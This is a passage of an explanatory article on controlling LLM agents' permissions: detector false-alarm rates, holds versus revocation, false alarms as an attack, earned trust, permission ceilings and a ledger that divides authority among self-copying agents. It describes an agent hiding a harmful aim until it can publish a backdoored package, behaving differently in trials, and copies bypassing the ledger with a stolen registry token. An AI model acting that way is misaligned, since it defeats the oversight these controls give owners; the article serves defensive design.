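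Khan and Syed support the design with six worked examples of decisions about reading and writing a resource. They ran no experiment and assume that something else supplies the alarms. Both designs change permissions in response to an alarm, so their value depends on how often the alarms are right.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector monitors 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are compromised. It flags 99 per cent of the compromised sessions and 0.1 per cent of the others.

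| | Compromised | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 9.9 | 1,000 | about 1,010 |

Only about 10 of the 1,010 alarms are real, or just under 1 per cent. In general, if a share π of sessions is compromised, the detector catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the proportion of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

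Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would catch, on average, only 0.1 more compromised sessions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would leave 100 false alarms, and about 9 per cent of all alarms would then be real.

Axelsson formalised this problem for intrusion detection about two decades ago, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). The survey also cites measurements from one large security operation, in which only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

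Current detectors for agents are much weaker than the one in the example. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that would rate a hijacked run as more suspicious than a harmless one 88 per cent of the time. When 2 per cent of runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1 per cent, one alert in 250 would be real. At the 2 per cent rate, about 12 per cent of alerts were real when the harmless runs were all ordinary, but 4 per cent were real when they were all hard to tell from attacks.

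A detector of agent failures in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) also becomes less precise when failures are rare. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, was close to 100 per cent on test data in which 87 per cent of runs had failed. Its expected precision falls to 25 per cent if 5 per cent of runs fail, and to 6 per cent if 1 per cent fail.

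The number of false alarms also depends on whether the detector tests whole sessions or individual tool calls. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per test, a detector that tests each session once flags 1,000 sound sessions in a million, while one that independently tests each of 20 calls in a session flags almost 20,000. In practice, flags cluster, so fewer sessions are flagged than independence would predict. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports that a threshold set to flag 5 per cent of calls flagged at least one call in 59 per cent of episodes, compared with about 69 per cent if the flags had been independent, so an owner who halted every flagged episode would still halt most episodes.

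### Pausing before revoking

In the example, there are 101 false alarms for every real one. Suppose revoking an uncompromised session's credentials creates four hours of work, because somebody has to issue new credentials and restart the task. Revoking after every alarm would waste about 4,000 hours. Holding the session's riskiest actions until someone has checked might take ten minutes each time, or 167 hours in all.

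Revocation could still be worth 4,000 hours, since a back door in customers' machines may do far more harm than losing that time. But if the hold prevents the same damage, it does so for about a twenty-fourth of the hours. To do this, the hold has to cover every route to serious harm that the reachability calculation finds, including the mailbox and the build server as well as uploads. The agent could meanwhile keep reading documentation and editing its own working copy.

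A hold also gives the owner time for a second test. Suppose this test catches 95 per cent of the compromised sessions that reach it and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. About 9.4 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, so nearly half of the sessions that fail both tests are compromised. Revoking their credentials makes much more sense than it did after one test. This assumes that the two tests make errors independently, which may not be true if both are language models.

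Some evidence, such as finding the company's upload key for sale, justifies immediate revocation regardless of how the agent has behaved. An alarm about the agent's conduct is usually more ambiguous, so a smaller response suits it better.

### False alarms as an attack

Any system that removes permissions after an alarm gives attackers a reason to cause alarms. Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack. Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in version 4.1 of the company's package, and the release agent is about to publish version 4.2, which repairs it. The criminals file bug reports containing text that resembles a prompt injection. The agent ignores the text, but the monitor flags the session and the system holds the upload. This gives the criminals more time to exploit the flaw, even though they haven't misled the agent or stolen anything.

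Passing alarms along a chain of agents can make it easier for an attacker to get an agent restricted. In Agent-ZTA, an attacker who plants text where the summariser will read it may be able to restrict the release agent. Agent-ZTA also refuses an operation when a required security report is missing or too old, so an attacker could restrict an agent by blocking those reports. Allowing operations without the reports would be worse, because an attacker could then block them before misusing the agent.

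Attackers can also trigger false alarms to hide an attack. If they add 1,000 to the 1,010 alarms in the example, reviewers have twice as much work and only about one alarm in 200 is real.

Shajari suggests requiring a second source before acting on an ambiguous alarm, limiting the response to the affected work and setting an audited procedure for restoring authority. Permissions could also return more slowly than they are removed, which stops an agent from repeatedly losing and regaining them. But slower restoration also helps an attacker, because a single false alarm then leaves the agent without its permissions for longer. Shajari didn't test any of these remedies against an attacker.

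### Trust earned in small jobs

Good conduct could be a reason to increase an agent's permissions. A new employee usually starts with supervised or reversible work and gets more responsibility after doing it well. Shajari proposes something similar for agents, which could start in a simulation and then move to small, closely watched tasks with real effects. Without such a procedure, a company has to guess at the start how far to trust an agent, and it may trust the agent too much because a restricted one isn't useful enough.

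A clean record is some evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that made serious mistakes in 0.3 per cent of tasks would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 independent tasks without one. So 1,000 clean tasks make a rate that high unlikely, at least for tasks of the same kind.

The main objection is that an agent's conduct in low-stakes work may not predict its conduct in high-stakes work. Shajari notes that simulated trading provides little evidence of how an agent will cope when its own orders move the market or a provider fails halfway through a transaction. An agent may also be able to tell a trial from real work and behave differently in each. Attackers have little reason to target an agent that can only correct spelling in the documentation, so it may not face a skilled prompt injection until the company gives it the upload key.

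How much a clean record should reassure the company depends on how a harmful agent would have behaved in the same trial. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the release agent has a harmful aim of its own. If an agent with such an aim would slip in 0.5 per cent of small tasks, and a sound agent never would, then 1,000 clean tasks reduce the chance to about 0.007 per cent. But if the harmful agent would behave perfectly until it could publish a package, its record would be the same as a sound agent's, and the chance would remain 1 per cent.

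Trials can still reveal incompetence, which is likely to be more common than concealed aims. A company can also make a trial resemble the real job, for example by having the agent publish to a test registry that looks like the real one and mixing hostile bug reports with the ordinary ones. Releasing each version to 1 per cent of customers first would limit the harm if the trial was misleading.

### A ceiling that good conduct can't raise

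Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, accept gradual increases in permission but object to letting an agent's performance raise the final limit. An agent's test results and task history often come from the same session that would gain authority, so an agent that writes and runs its own tests can influence whether it gets more permissions.

Their design fixes a ceiling B when the user first grants authority. At any later time t, the system may propose a set of permissions, and the agent receives

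Pₜ = proposed permissions ∩ B

The system can reduce the agent's permissions freely, but it can increase them only if the evidence meets conditions set in the original grant. It can never increase them beyond the upper bound B, which only a new grant from the user can raise. If the agent can produce the required evidence itself, its owner should assume that it can obtain everything in B. A limit below B is secure only if at least one condition for raising it depends on something outside the agent's control, such as an independent evaluator or a person's signature.

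Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected action can exceed the ceilings users have set, provided every such action passes through a monitor that the agent can't alter and that never underestimates what an action will do. They took no measurements, and they acknowledge that a high ceiling gives weak protection and a low one interrupts useful work. Since the release agent has to be able to upload, its ceiling can't rule out a back door.

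### When an agent changes under an old grant

An agent that a user authorised in March may be quite different by June but still use the same grant. Zhang and Zhang therefore add a second condition, a "transition envelope" that lists the kinds of change after which the grant remains valid. Any other change suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the agent's permissions remain below the ceiling.

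They consider changes such as a new model, a new tool, a new sub-agent and a weakened approval rule. Text can matter as much as new software. If the release agent saves an instruction from a bug report as a standing rule in its memory, that rule may affect later releases. The task can also change while the agent stays the same, as when the agent moves from testing to publishing.

Requiring a new grant after every change to any file would catch all recorded changes, but would also stop the agent after harmless ones. Checking only the list of tools would miss changes to the model or memory. Somebody has to decide which changes matter. The monitor also has to be able to detect those changes, which may be impossible with a rented model.

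Model updates also weaken earned trust. In Shajari's design, evidence about one model may not apply to its replacement. If the release agent completes 20 tasks a day, it needs 50 days to build a record of 1,000 tasks. A company that changes models every two months would then have only about ten days to benefit from that record.

### When one agent becomes two

When an agent can copy itself, a limit on each agent doesn't limit what the copies can do together. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If both inherit the full grant, they can spend 200 units between them, even though each stays within the original limit.

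Their solution is a ledger, kept outside the agents, that divides authority instead of copying it. Suppose the release agent may send 100 emails to customers and has sent 25 when the company replaces it with two copies. If b₁ and b₂ are the copies' budgets, the ledger requires

b₁ + b₂ ≤ 100 − 25 = 75

The copies could receive 45 and 30. In the version Zhu and Wang built, only one copy can receive the right to upload. The ledger activates both copies and deactivates the original in a single step, so the old and new agents never hold the authority at the same time. If the copy with 45 later splits, its successors share what remains of the 45.

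A rollback restores an earlier version of an agent, perhaps because an update introduced a fault. The restored files may have the same hash as last month's, but the ledger gives the restored agent a new serial number and treats it as a new principal. Emails the agent has already sent still count against its budget, and any grants revoked since last month stay revoked. Otherwise, someone could refill a spent budget by restoring a backup.

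Each agent's record also lists its ancestors. If the company revokes an ancestor, each descendant's next protected request fails, even if the descendant was offline during the revocation. A descendant that the company wants to keep needs a new grant from outside that line of descent.

Under these rules, whether an agent is the same principal depends on the ledger's records rather than its code, and two identical copies are separate principals. An updated agent can continue its predecessor's work with whatever authority remains, once someone outside the agent's control has approved it.

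Zhu and Wang tested the rules on 32 prepared cases, 14 that the system should allow and 18 that it should refuse, and it decided all of them correctly. They also wrote simplified versions of other approaches:

| Approach | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Keep the grant while the session lasts | 14 |
| Refuse any change to the agent | 18 |
| Revoke along delegation links | 23 |
| Give each successor the same fixed ceiling | 29 |
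| Divide authority through the ledger | 32 |

Since Zhu and Wang chose the cases to bring out differences between the approaches, the scores don't show how often each one would fail in use. They also connected the ledger to two public systems for self-modifying agents. In one, the Darwin Gödel Machine, they made a single edit they wrote themselves and didn't run the system's own evolutionary process.

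The proofs rest on ten assumptions. Among other things, every protected action must pass through a broker that checks the ledger, and the ledger must record every copy and its parent. Those records must survive crashes, and someone the agent doesn't control must approve any new version. The proofs don't establish that this person judged the new version well. They also don't cover merging, so two copies that combine into one would need a separate grant.

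The description of each agent must cover everything relevant to security. The version Zhu and Wang built has eight fields, including the code, the choice of model and the memory policy, but none for the memory's contents. A malicious rule saved to memory from a bug report would therefore not count as a change of agent.

The assumption about the broker is the hardest to meet when agents hold credentials as text. An unregistered copy would get no authority from the ledger, but if it had the company's registry token, it could upload directly to the registry without changing the ledger's total.
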